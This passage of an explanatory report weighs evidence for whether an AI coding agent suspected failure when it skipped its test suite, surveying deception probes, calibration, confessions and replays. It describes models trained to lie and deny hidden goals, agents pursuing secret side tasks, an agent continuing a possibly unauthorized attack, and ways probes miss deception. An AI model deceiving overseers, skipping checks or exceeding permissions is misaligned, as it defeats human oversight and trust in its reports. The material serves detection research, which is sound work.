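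That probe is also limited as evidence about an individual agent, because Zhang and colleagues recorded activations from a different model. They replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM's activations can help detect a misleading report, but they show how GLM processed the text, not what Gemini suspected when it wrote it.

### Newer tests of deception probes

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested deception probes on models trained to lie. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behavior that it would deny. One version, for example, treated the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

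The table compares an Apollo-style probe with two methods that question the model afterward. One is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The other comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which proposed that a model that has just lied will answer even unrelated questions differently. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

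| Method | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still ranked trained lies above honest responses 75% of the time. But its balanced accuracy was close to chance, because nearly equal shares of the lies and the honest responses scored above the threshold. The researchers had set that threshold using ordinary chat, and it was in the wrong place for these models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

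Better training data may help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the data changed, but that training on varied writing styles brought the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single general probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. An investigator would have to know the type of deception in advance to get the larger gain.

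The most encouraging results come from a much larger dataset. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labeled transcripts and tested them on agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. Their strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, one of the two benchmarks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the side task began than language models reading the transcript did. But they set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself, which guaranteed the 1% rate there but might not on new tasks. They acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

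All these error rates also depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A model may make a false statement to mislead someone, but it may also have just learned that the statement gets a certain result, be playing a role, or believe the statement because of its prompt. Even simple labels can be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check a published dataset of lies about multiple-choice questions, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies.

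Suspicion is easier to label than deception because researchers can compare it with a forecast. They have no such check for motive, so motive is as hard to label as deception.

### Calibration and "high probability"

A threshold turns the score into a yes or no, which discards how far the score was from the threshold. In the opening example, suppose that 60 of the 170 positive readings at the 10% false-positive rate are far above the threshold and 110 are just above it. If the agent suspected a failure in 50 of the 60 and 30 of the 110, a positive reading is correct 83% of the time when the score is far above the threshold but only 27% of the time when it is just above.

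If a probe is well calibrated, the agent suspected a failure in about 80% of the skipped runs that score about 0.8. Researchers can check this by grouping skipped runs by score and comparing each group with the copies' forecasts. The calibration holds only while suspicion stays as common as it was in the runs used for calibration. If the agent suspected a failure in half of those runs, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that it suspected one. If it suspects a failure in only 10% of later skips, the starting odds are nine times lower, so the same score means odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

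Judging whether an agent met the legal test involves two probabilities. One is the agent's own estimate of the chance that the suite would fail, which has to be high. The other is how sure the investigator is about that estimate. A probe trained on forecasts can address both, because it predicts the agent's estimate and researchers can measure how far off its predictions usually are.

For example, suppose researchers count an estimate of 70% or more as a "high probability", and the probe's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the probe reads the agent's estimate as 75%, there is about a 63% chance that the true estimate was at least 70%. With a reading of 90%, the chance is about 91%. An investigator might reasonably act on the second reading but not the first.

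The 70% cutoff is a choice. A cutoff below 50% would be odd because it would include cases where the agent thinks a pass is more likely, and near-certainty of a failure falls outside willful blindness. Researchers should pick the cutoff before they look at the case and report whether 60% or 80% would change their conclusion.

### What a negative reading means

With a 10% false-positive rate, the example has 830 negative readings, and in 20 of them the probe missed a real suspicion, so a negative reading lowers the chance that the model suspected the answer from 10% to 2.4%. That figure is low mainly because suspicion was rare to begin with. If the transcript had already led the investigator to put the chance at 50%, a negative reading would lower it only to 18%.

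The correction to the Apollo threshold shows that the share of deceptive responses a probe catches matters more for negative readings than for positive ones. If 10% of responses were deceptive and the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, a drop in that share from 96% to 73.2% would lower the chance that a positive reading is correct only from 91% to 89%. But the probe would miss 27% of deceptive responses instead of 4%.

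A probe that only separates "suspected" from "did not suspect" can't show whether a correct negative reading means the model was indifferent to the result or confident that the check would pass. A negative reading could also be wrong because the probe is weak or the threshold is too strict. Even a strong probe can miss a suspicion if it reads the wrong layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one a fifth and the other two thirds of the way through the model. Moving from the earlier layer to the later one raised a linear probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 for lies about whether the model was human or an AI, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 for deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions.

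On another dataset, where models falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the same kind of probe usually scored lies lower than honest responses, with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.14. The activations still contained useful information, because a probe trained on examples from that dataset reached about 0.95. A probe trained on other data can therefore give a low score because the signal is reversed.

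A linear probe can also miss information that isn't encoded linearly, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Suppose two activations match (both high or both low) when the agent expects a failure and differ when it expects a pass. No weighted sum of the two can separate these cases, but a probe that multiplies them can.

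More flexible probes help only sometimes. Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from a probe that included products of activations. But in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on Kimi K3, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, small neural networks using the same activations reached 0.94, and probes that also combined tokens and layers reached 0.98.

The suspicion may also be inactive when the probe reads the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With business customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, for whom the model behaved normally, it caught 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it is in its role for free users. A coding agent's suspicion might likewise appear only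 when someone asks about the patch.

Researchers can make a negative reading more informative by testing the probe on the same run. They would copy the run, add an obvious bug to the patch and confirm that the agent now predicts a higher chance of failure. If the probe's score doesn't rise too, the original negative reading means little. If the score does rise, the agent probably had no suspicion of similar strength at that token in the original run, although it may have had a weaker one or one that took a different form.

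### Other evidence about the same run

The agent's written reasoning is the most direct alternative to a probe. If the agent wrote "this will probably break the tests" and then skipped them, that is good evidence that it suspected the answer. In Cooney and colleagues' comparison, a language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, better than any other method. But they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favored that method. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, the method's balanced accuracy on prompted lies was only 0.53.

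A model's motive can remain unclear even when its reasoning is explicit. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an OpenAI agent that noted in its reasoning that attacking the company Hugging Face might be unauthorized, then continued. The note doesn't establish that the agent cared more about succeeding, because if the agent had stopped, the same note would have fit the explanation that it understood the limit and respected it.

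An investigator could also ask the agent afterward whether it had expected the tests to fail, but models sometimes confess to things that aren't true. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, and it falsely confessed to four things, including having a hidden objective. On questions about four specific behaviors, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. An admission from the coding agent is therefore informative only if researchers know how often the same model admits this about runs where it expected the tests to pass.

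Researchers can apply a lie detector to an answer that the model didn't choose. They add a question such as "Did you expect the test suite to pass?", fill in "Yes" as the model's reply and read the activations. They then do the same with "No" and compare the two scores, which removes any bias that the transcript adds to both. This method suits willful blindness better than testing the model's final report, because a model that only suspects a failure may not believe that its report is false. As with a forecast, though, the question could create the expectation.

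Hollinsworth and colleagues used preset answers in their tests. In one, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, which was true for only one of them. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which model was lying, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, though, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, while comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying gave 0.913, so an investigator should try that simpler comparison first.

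Another way to read the activations is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it. If a probe's score came mainly from a feature for angry comments, they would have reason to distrust it. But sparse features don't seem to make detection more accurate. On Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues' linear probes did about as well on sparse features as on the original activations, or slightly worse.

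Some newer tools turn activations into text. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask it what result the coding agent expects. Hollinsworth and colleagues used such oracles to help investigate a model whose lies their probe had mostly missed. But an oracle can give a fluent answer based only on what usually happens in a coding session, so its error rates need to be measured, like a probe's, on runs where the agent's forecast is known. Cooney and colleagues caution that reliable and general evidence from a model's internals is hard to get in practice.

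### Which evidence errs independently

Agreement between two methods is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a second method has the same error rates as the probe in the example, catching 80 of the 100 suspicions and wrongly flagging 90 of the other 900 runs. If their errors are independent, both methods will flag 64 of the suspicious runs and only 9 of the others, so 88% of the runs that both flag involve a suspicion. If they mostly make the same errors, they might both flag 75 suspicious runs and 60 others. Only 56% of the runs that both flag would then involve a suspicion, not much better than the 47% for the probe alone.

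Probes, sparse features and activation oracles are likely to share errors when they read the same activations. If the suspicion isn't present at the token they read, all of them will miss it. A preset answer adds new activations, but a probe reading them may still respond to the same misleading topics. Forecasts from copies also do little to confirm a probe trained on such forecasts, since the probe may have learned their errors.

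Written reasoning and direct questions can also fail together, because a model that conceals its suspicion in one may conceal it in the other. Their errors are more likely to be independent of a probe's, though the same alarming text can affect all three. Replays with changed consequences test what the agent does, so they depend on neither the probe nor the agent's honesty, but they can go wrong when an edit changes more than the researchers intended. The best combination for a single case is therefore probably a probe, the written reasoning and replays, after researchers have measured how often the three err together on runs with known forecasts.

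### What each finding supports

| Finding | Strongest conclusion it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The probe has a high AUROC on skipped runs | The probe usually ranks runs with a suspicion above runs without one | Any conclusion about a particular run |
| Positive reading, with a threshold set on unrelated chat | This run scores higher than nearly all ordinary chat | A 99% chance that the agent suspected a failure |
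| Positive reading, with error rates and the frequency of suspicion measured on similar skipped runs | The agent suspected a failure, with a stated probability such as 90% | That the suspicion caused the skip, since it may have been disconnected from the decision |
| Negative reading alone | This probe found no sign of suspicion | That the agent was indifferent or expected a pass |
| Negative reading, and the probe detects a bug added to the same run | A suspicion of similar strength was probably absent at that token | That the agent had no weaker suspicion and none at another point |
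| Written reasoning that predicts a failure before the skip | The agent recognized that a failure was likely | That it skipped the suite to avoid the result |
| An admission after the run | The model says, when asked, that it expected a failure | That it expected one when it skipped the suite |
| Positive readings from a probe and a sparse feature at the same token | The activations contain a pattern associated with expected failures | Two independent confirmations of suspicion |
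| Well-calibrated positive reading, and replays in which the agent skips much less often when a failure is welcome | The agent probably suspected a failure and probably skipped the suite because a failure was unwelcome | Certainty about this skip, or the same conclusion about the agent's other skips |
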